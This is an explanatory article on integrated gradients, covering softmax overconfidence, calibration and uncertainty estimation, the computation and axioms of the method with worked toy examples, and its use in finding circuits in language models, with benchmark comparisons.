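# Integrated gradients and their use in measuring the uncertainty of neural network predictions

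## Background: gradients, attributions and the confidence of a classifier

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among the features of its input. For an image that a network labels "leopard", the method gives every pixel a number, and the numbers add up to the network's "leopard" score for that image minus its "leopard" score for a neutral reference image. People mostly use the method to see which parts of the input a prediction is based on. Some researchers also use these numbers to judge whether to trust the prediction. Both uses depend on how a classifier arrives at a prediction and how reliable the prediction's probability is.

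### From features to a predicted class

A classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers, the features, such as the brightness of each pixel or the entries in a row of a table. Its first output is one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence.

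A toy classifier sorts fruit into apples, pears and plums by weight $x_1$ and sugar content $x_2$, each in units of its typical value. The apple logit is $2x_1 + x_2$, the pear logit is $x_2$, and the plum logit is always 0. A fruit with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ has logits 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts "apple" with a softmax confidence of 84%.

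The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the apple logit, it is 2 for weight and 1 for sugar, whatever the fruit. For the apple *probability*, it depends on the fruit's features. The gradient with respect to weight is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.26 for the fruit above. If that fruit were ten times heavier and ten times sweeter, the logits would be 30, 10 and 0. The apple probability would be about two billionths below 1, and its gradient with respect to weight would be practically zero, even though weight is the main reason the probability is so high. This state, in which an output hardly responds to a feature any more, is called saturation, and it makes the plain gradient a poor measure of what a feature contributed.

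An attribution is a number for one feature, in the units of the output, that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to that output. In the toy case, compared with a fruit whose features are both zero, weight adds 2 to the apple logit and sugar adds 1, which accounts for all 3. In a real network the gradient varies with the input, so integrated gradients averages it along the straight line from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input and multiplies the average by the feature's change. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) follows ordinary practice, taking 50 steps from a baseline of zeros and attributing the logit of the predicted class, which avoids the flattening that softmax introduces.

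### Why a high probability can accompany a wrong answer

Softmax produces positive numbers that sum to one, whether or not the input resembles the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) traced many overconfident predictions to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Their handwritten-digit classifier had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on the digits it misclassified.

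Those networks were small and dated from 2016, but a mathematical result covers a much wider family. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input (ReLU units). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays inside a single region that extends to infinity. There the gaps between the logits grow linearly with the factor, so the softmax confidence tends to 1. The oversized fruit is the simplest example. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in that region, which is a weak condition.

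The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues point out. They also show that networks of another type, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data. The problem therefore comes from a common architecture, and changing the architecture can remove it. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one suitably built class rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

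Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. For a digit classifier, a photograph of a shoe and a handwritten letter are both OOD, but the letter is the harder case because it looks so much like a digit.

### Calibration, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. If a calibrated classifier makes a thousand predictions at about 80% confidence, about 800 of them are right. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's size.

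Modern networks vary in how well they are calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration got worse even as networks made fewer mistakes. People often repeat this as a general law, but Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found its calibration error close to zero before any correction. Some networks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their confidence implies. These results can't be assumed to hold on unfamiliar data, because an earlier comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data shift.

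Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. For a single prediction, the standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and with three classes its maximum is 1.10, when the probability is split evenly. The prediction for the ordinary fruit has an entropy of 0.52.

Entropy can be high for two quite different reasons. In the terms that Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, use, aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if one knew the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle reduce. A single network's entropy does not separate the two. With $M$ networks that solve the same task, and $\bar p$ as the average of their probabilities, a split is possible:

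$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions, is the aleatoric part. The last term is the epistemic part. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, so this term measures disagreement among the networks.

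Suppose two networks each assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two classes. The total entropy is 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. Now suppose one network assigns 0.99 and 0.01 and the other assigns the reverse. The average prediction is still 0.5 and 0.5 and the total entropy is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is now epistemic. The reliability of this split depends on the set of networks. If they all make the same mistake, the epistemic part is near zero.

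### The usual ways to estimate uncertainty

The estimate that requires the least computation is the softmax confidence, which needs one pass through the network and no extra data. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later work. They had noticed that confidence can be misleading as a probability and still be useful for ranking inputs. Misclassified and unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones, even where all the confidences were too high.

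Calibration methods adjust a trained classifier's probabilities using held-out labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, fitted to those examples. In the fruit example, $T = 2$ lowers the probability of apple from 84% to 63%, and $T = 0.62$ raises it to 95%, but the predicted class stays the same. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average $T$ of 0.62 for two underconfident classifiers of brain-tumour scans, where scaling cut the calibration error from about 0.07 to 0.02. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the logits, which learns a shift as well as a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that, for two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a shift of zero. Neither method solves the theorem's problem with far-away inputs, because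 a fixed scale and shift do not stop the logits from growing without limit.

A deep ensemble consists of copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. Their probabilities are averaged to make a prediction, and their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this use of ensembles, which until then had served mainly to improve accuracy. *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that training and running $N$ networks takes $N$ times as much computation as training and running one.

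Dropout sampling runs one model several times on the same input. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. If it stays on after training, the outputs vary between passes, and this variation can be treated like disagreement in an ensemble. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) credits Gal and Ghahramani (2016) with the argument that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all plausible settings of the weights. The brain-tumour study used 20 passes per scan, and Mikriukov and colleagues used 50 for their tabular networks.

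### Testing a confidence score

A useful score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, or familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three correct predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Halving all five confidences would not change the AUROC, so it does not measure calibration.

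The AUROC also averages over every possible threshold, whereas a working system has to use one. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of negative cases that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of positive cases pass. It can look much worse than the AUROC for the same score. Lafage and colleagues' vision transformer had an AUROC of 91% and a false positive rate of 38% on images clearly different from the training classes. On images closer to those classes, the AUROC was 78% and the false positive rate was 63%.

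Selective prediction tests how well a model performs when users reject its least confident predictions and rely on the rest, as many want to do. The same transformer misclassified 19.3% of all test images, but only 9.8% of the 80% on which it was most confident. An ensemble of three lowered that error rate to 8.5%. Plotting accuracy at every rejection rate gives a curve, and the area under it is a common summary.

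Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods with the same protocol. The results below are for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are called "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not.

| Method | What it needs | Area under accuracy–rejection curve | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | one pass | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
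| Temperature scaling | held-out labelled data | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Dropout sampling | several passes | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ten | ten trained networks | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

The single network does very well at rejection. An ensemble of ten networks improves on it by less than 0.01, and part of that gain presumably comes from better predictions rather than a better ranking of them. The ensemble's extra computation is worthwhile mainly on far OOD images. Dropout sampling adds almost nothing here, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored below the single network on all three measures.

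Temperature scaling is harder to interpret. It helped with OOD images and hurt rejection, although it cannot change any predicted class. It most likely changed the order in which images would be rejected. This fits the warning in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) that calibration can shift the scores of correct and incorrect predictions in unwanted ways. In tests by Lafage and colleagues, temperature scaling made OOD detection slightly worse. Plain softmax confidence, which takes little compute, is therefore a rather strong competitor to any attribution-based score, at least for catching mistakes on familiar data.

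### Three questions about attributions and uncertainty

Attributions and uncertainty are connected in three ways, which are easy to confuse because their vocabulary overlaps. Mikriukov and colleagues cite separate work on each.

Ordinary attributions, such as 2 for weight and 1 for sugar, can be used to compute a single confidence score for the whole prediction. One such score, attribution-based confidence, measures how often the predicted class stays the same when one alters mainly the features with large attributions. The tests above apply to it without change.

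Finding which features cause a measured uncertainty is a different task, because we now divide the entropy among the features. With both features at zero, the toy classifier has an entropy of 1.10. Raising weight alone to 1 lowers it to 0.67, while raising sugar alone lowers it only to 1.02, so most of the certainty about this fruit comes from its weight. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such explanations are useful in practice because people who understand why a system is uncertain can act to reduce the uncertainty.

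The attribution is itself uncertain, since weight's share may change if the network is retrained or the input is slightly altered. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to randomly altered copies of the input. The random noise and the number of copies can change which features rank highest. However, a stable attribution does not guarantee a sound prediction. For the fruit that is ten times too heavy and ten times too sweet, weight contributes 20 to the apple logit and sugar contributes 10, and a little measurement noise hardly changes either number. The softmax confidence that the fruit is an apple is nearly 1, although no such apple exists.

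## How integrated gradients are computed

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to address saturation, which it illustrates with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ its gradient is therefore 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by $x$. Both values suggest that $x$ doesn't matter, even though $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2.

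Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in $f$.

### The formula and why the attributions add up

For feature $i$ of an input $x$, with baseline $x'$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

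Here $F$ is the output to explain, which has to be a single number, such as one logit. The variable $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the actual input ($\alpha = 1$). At $\alpha = 0.5$, every feature is halfway between its two values. As $\alpha$ increases, all features change together, each at its own constant rate.

The integral is the average rate at which the output changes with feature $i$ along the path from the baseline to the input, because the interval from 0 to 1 has length 1. The factor in front is the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline, and multiplying by it converts the rate into an amount in the units of the output. A feature with the same value in both therefore always gets an attribution of zero, however steep the gradient is.

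Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone, $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. Each feature changes at the rate $x_i - x'_i$, so

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem gives $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, each term of the sum becomes one attribution. Therefore

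$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The kinks of ReLU units don't affect the integral if the line crosses them only at isolated points, because single points add nothing to an integral. Curved paths from baseline to input also satisfy completeness, so choosing the straight line requires a separate argument, which is given with the axioms.

By completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. If the baseline output is close to zero, the attributions can be read as dividing up the output itself, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that it is. The apple logit of the toy fruit classifier meets this condition because it is 0 when both features are 0, but the apple probability does not, because it is one third at that baseline.

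### A worked example with two features

The function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at the input $(2, 3)$. Its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and its gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the line consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 2 \times 1.5 = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3 \times 1 = 3$$

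The sum is 6, which equals $F(2,3) - F(0,0) = 6 - 0$.

With the baseline $(1, 1)$, the line consists of the points $(1 + \alpha, 1 + 2\alpha)$. The first feature now travels a distance of 1 and the second a distance of 2:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1 \times 2 = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times 1.5 = 3$$

The sum is 5, which equals $6 - 1$. The function and the input are the same as before, but the two features no longer get equal shares. Both results are correct because they account for different changes in the output, the first from 0 to 6 and the second from 1 to 6.

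A local gradient can overstate a feature's contribution as well as miss it. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. These add up to 12, twice the output, because each gradient at the input is twice its average along the path from zero.

### The algorithm and its error

For a real network nobody can solve the integral on paper, so the software replaces it with a sum:

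1. Choose a number of steps $m$ and compute the points $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
2. Run the network on each point and take the gradient of the chosen output with respect to every feature.
3. Average the $m$ gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the two differ too much, increase $m$ and start again.

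Computing integrated gradients takes $m$ forward and backward passes through the network. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features, because one backward pass computes the gradient for all of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and testing them by changing one at a time would take that many passes. The points on the line are independent of each other, so the computer can process them in batches. The tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses batches of 32.

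Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. For a translation system, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps, which they attributed to the network being highly nonlinear. According to the TensorFlow tutorial, an accurate result can take thousands of steps, though its examples use 55 for a picture of a panda and 240 for a picture of a fireboat.

As the fireboat picture brightens from black, the network's probability for "fireboat" climbs early, flattens from about $\alpha = 0.6$, and ends near 40%. Because the probability has saturated, even though it is well below 1, the last two fifths of the path contribute little to the attribution, much like the flat half of the ReLU example.

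In the product example, with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the sum in step 1, both attributions come out as $3(1 + 1/m)$ instead of 3. Five steps give 3.6 each, for a total of 7.2 instead of 6. Twenty steps give 3.15, an error of 5%, and 300 steps give 3.01. The estimate is too high because the sum takes the gradient at the far end of each step, where it is largest. The trapezoidal rule, which the tutorial uses, averages the gradients at both ends of each step. In this example the gradient changes linearly along the path, so the rule is exact with a single step.

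The check in step 5 only catches errors in the total. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Five steps of the plain sum give 1.2 and −1.2. Both are wrong by 20%, but they add up to zero, the exact difference in output, so the check passes. Although a failed check proves that $m$ is too small, passing is weaker evidence that $m$ is large enough, so it makes sense to also double $m$ and see whether the individual attributions change.

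Completeness also holds only for signed attributions. The tutorial draws its heat maps by adding up *absolute* values over the three colour channels. That is reasonable for a picture, but the values in the picture generally no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

### Logit or probability

The formula leaves the choice of $F$ open, and sources differ. The TensorFlow tutorial differentiates the softmax probability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses the logit of the predicted class, as do Mikriukov and colleagues.

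A one-layer model shows what the choice changes. Suppose the output is $F(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features and $H$ is some smooth function. The gradient with respect to feature $i$ is then $w_i H'(w \cdot x)$. Along the path only $H'$ varies, and it is the same for every feature. The integral therefore affects all attributions alike, and completeness fixes their total. This gives a closed form, which Bhusal and colleagues credit to earlier work by Chalasani and colleagues:

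$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big]\,\frac{(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i}{w \cdot (x - x')}$$

Let the weights be $(2, 1)$, the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline zero, with no constant term. The weighted sum is 3, and the first feature contributes two thirds of it. If $F$ is the logit, $H$ is the identity function, the output rises from 0 to 3, and the attributions are 2 and 1. If $F$ is the probability, $H$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and the output rises from 0.5 to 0.953. The first feature still receives two thirds of the rise, so the attributions are 0.30 and 0.15.

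With three or more classes, the features' shares can change too. For the ordinary fruit, weight and sugar contributed 2 and 1 to the apple logit. Integrating the gradient of the apple *probability* numerically gives about 0.43 for weight and 0.08 for sugar, so the ratio rises from 2:1 to about 5:1. The ratio changes because the apple probability also depends on the other classes' logits. Sugar raises the pear logit exactly as much as the apple logit, so it makes apple more likely relative to plum but not relative to pear.

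Logits have another weakness as targets. Adding $5x_2$ to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities for any fruit, but it raises sugar's attribution for the apple logit from 1 to 6. So part of a logit attribution can come from something that doesn't affect the prediction. Taking the difference between two logits removes this part, because any term added to both cancels. For apple minus pear, the attributions are 2 for weight and 0 for sugar, with or without the added $5x_2$.

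Probabilities need more steps when they saturate. If the one-layer model's input is moved to $(10, 10)$, the logit is 30. One step still gives exact attributions for the logit. The probability, however, does nearly all of its rise in the first sixth of the path, and five steps of the plain sum miss most of it, so the attributions add up to 0.015 instead of 0.5. Fifty steps give 0.425, still 15% too low, and 300 give 0.488. The completeness check detects the error here because the errors in the attributions all have the same sign and can't cancel in the sum.

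### Text

For language networks, integrated gradients use embeddings rather than words, because there is no halfway point between two sentences. The network first turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and a straight line connects any two embeddings. One applies the formula to each coordinate and adds up the results for each token. Completeness then holds for tokens as it did for pixels. The points between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any text, and neither does the usual baseline, an embedding of zeros.

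Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The phrase "how many" received a high attribution for numeric answers, as expected. The name "charles" received a high attribution for yes-or-no answers, which exposed an accidental pattern that the network had learned. For their translation system, they treated the probability of each output token as a separate $F$. Most of the attribution for the German output "morgen" went to the English input "morning".

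### Hidden units

Nothing in the formula requires the features to be inputs. One can treat the values inside the network, its activations, as the features and the rest of the network as the function. In work on language models, the baseline for a hidden unit is usually its activation on a second sentence that calls for a different answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the attribution of unit $v$ as

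$$\mathrm{IG}_v = \Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(x;\, v = v_\alpha)}{\partial v}\,d\alpha$$

Here $v_\alpha$ moves from the unit's activation on the second sentence to its activation on the first, $\Delta v$ is the total change, and $M$ is the output for the first sentence with the unit's activation set to $v_\alpha$. If there is no natural second sentence, $v_\alpha$ starts from zero.

If only one unit changes activation, completeness makes this integral equal to the effect of switching that unit from one activation to the other. Two runs of the network can measure that effect directly, so the integral saves no computation. It saves computation when all the units in a layer change together, because the same few backward passes then compute each unit's share of the total effect.

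### Finding circuits in language models

Hidden-unit attributions are mainly used to search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that are enough to produce some behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The network's nodes are attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's position separately. Its edges are the connections between nodes. In the agreement example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", but "is" to "are" after the corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet".

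Activation patching tests one edge at a time. The researcher runs the model on the clean sentence, replaces the edge's activation with its value from the corrupted sentence, and records how much the output changes. Even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so testing them all this way is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient at the clean sentence.

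That is again a local gradient, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the score is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, no matter how much the activation matters. The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with measured effects and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates that were on average about twice as large as the measured effects.

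Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG. They move the *input embeddings* in $m$ steps from the corrupted sentence to the clean one and average the gradients they find inside the network on the way. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(a'_u - a_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

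Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the clean and the corrupted sentence, and $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of node $u$ on them. $L$ is the loss, which is low when the model prefers the right answer, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Five steps were enough in the paper's tests.

Strictly speaking, this is no longer integrated gradients for the hidden unit. The embeddings move along a straight line at constant speed, but the activations inside the network generally don't, so completeness can fail. Suppose a network computes $h = x^2$ and then outputs $h^2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2h$, or $2x^2$, which averages 2/3 over evenly spaced values of $x$, so this version gives $h$ a score of 2/3. Moving $h$ itself evenly from 0 to 1 gives the correct score of 1.

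The second variant, EAP-IG-activations, takes more computation. According to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), it needs on the order of $Z \times L$ passes for $Z$ steps and $L$ layers, while the variant that moves the inputs needs $Z$. With five steps and 32 layers, that is roughly 160 passes instead of 5.

The target can also be a measure of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applies EAP-IG to a measure of the confidence that language models state in words, to find the connections that inflate that confidence.

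### Results on circuit benchmarks

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value and measure how much of the original behaviour remains, with 1 meaning all of it. When Hanna and colleagues ran this test on six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits matched or beat EAP circuits on every task. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on a task about the order of years and at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on identifying who receives an object in a sentence, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits from actual activation patching soon passed 0.8.

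Saturation may not fully explain the improvement. EAP-IG's estimates of the measured effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges was further from the true ranking. But it did better on the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) widened the comparison to four tasks and to models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and summarizes the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out the parts that reduce the model's support for the right answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. MIB also includes a small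 model trained to contain a known circuit, for which one can compute an AUROC over edges.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for MIB's standard methods and for newer entries. The CMD and CPR figures below are averages of those scores over eleven pairs of model and task. The AUROC figures come from MIB.

| Method | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean CPR (higher is better) | AUROC, known circuit |
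|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.724 | – | 0.44 |
| Node patching, plain gradient | 0.394 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Node patching with IG | 0.320 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| EAP, plain gradient | 0.075 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving inputs | 0.068 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.095 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with moving inputs does best on average, and the table supports this. Its lead in CMD is small, however, and comes from a single model-task pair, Qwen-2.5 on the task about who receives an object, where the distance falls from 0.15 to 0.02. Without that pair, plain EAP is slightly ahead. In CPR, EAP-IG scores higher on all eleven pairs.

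Exact activation patching was not always the best method either, even where it was practical to run. On that same Qwen pair its distance was 0.49, far worse than any of the approximations. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave it too few examples, but they also point to a more fundamental problem, which is that both it and attribution methods score edges one at a time, while isolating a circuit removes thousands at once.

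Newer entries improved on EAP-IG partly by using its scores more carefully. Arad and colleagues report that one team noticed the same edge can get a positive score on one example and a negative score on another from the same task, so the team resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. Another team averaged several EAP variants with a method that learns which edges to prune, and raised the CPR for GPT-2 small on the same task from 1.85 to 2.43. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, however, the sign-filtering entry did worse than plain EAP-IG with moving inputs, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14.

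By 2026 there was a faster alternative to integrated gradients for this task. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, at their values for the given sentence. This makes the network linear, so RelP needs only one backward pass, while their integrated gradients needed ten. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP gave more faithful circuits in almost all settings and came close to perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues also found it to be the best attribution method on MIB.

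All these scores depend on the corrupted sentence, which serves as the baseline. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different corrupted sentences for the same task lead to systematically different circuits. Its method ranks the parts of a network without a corrupted sentence, by looking for directions shared by the gradients of many paraphrases. On twelve tasks in two small models, it performed about as well as the EAP family or better.

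## What the axioms establish

Attribution methods are hard to test. If a heat map highlights the grass behind a dog, the method may be wrong, or the network may rely on the grass. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that reliably separated the two cases, so they started from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them all.

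### Six axioms and the methods that break them

Sensitivity applies when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ too. That feature must then get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, as the example of saturation showed. Two older methods for images, deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, fail on a slightly larger function:

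$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both methods send a signal backwards through the network and set it to zero at any ReLU unit where it is negative. Here the signal on its way to $x_2$ is never positive, so both assign $x_2$ an attribution of zero.

Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. The function $g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ always equals $f$, although it is built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two methods that also work backwards through the network, give $f$ and $g$ different attributions. To avoid the zero gradients found in flat regions, they divide each unit's total change in output from the baseline by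 its total change in input. Unlike gradients, these ratios do not obey the chain rule.

At the input $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, both networks output 1. In $f$, the outer unit's input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of these changes is one half, so DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. In $g$, the ratio is 1, so DeepLIFT assigns 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$. Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks.

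How much this axiom matters depends on the purpose. RelP, the faster alternative for finding circuits, freezes some parts of the network, so its result can depend on how the function is written. For example, writing $x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and freezing one factor gives a gradient of $x$ instead of $2x$. This may not be a defect when finding circuits, because researchers are then studying the implementation itself.

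Linearity means that the attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$. At $(2, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes 3 and 3 to the two inputs for $x_1x_2$, and 2 and 0 for $x_1$, so it attributes 5 and 3 for $x_1x_2 + x_1$. Attribution magnitudes are not linear, because the first input's attribution has magnitude 2 for both $x_1$ and $-x_1$ at this point, but magnitude 0 for their sum.

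The dummy axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues list as a second part of sensitivity, requires that any feature the function does not depend on receive zero attribution. Dividing the change in output equally among all features satisfies the other five axioms, so only dummy rules out this crude method.

Gradient times input violates completeness, the property derived earlier, for $x_1x_2$. For integrated gradients, completeness implies sensitivity. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others get zero attribution, so that feature must receive the whole difference in output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this implication does not hold for attribution methods in general, because a method could satisfy completeness and still give attribution to a feature that never changed.

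The 2017 proof of completeness also had a gap, because it assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, cite Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 rather than 1. Their corrected proof requires a bounded rate of change and a gradient at almost every point *of the path*.

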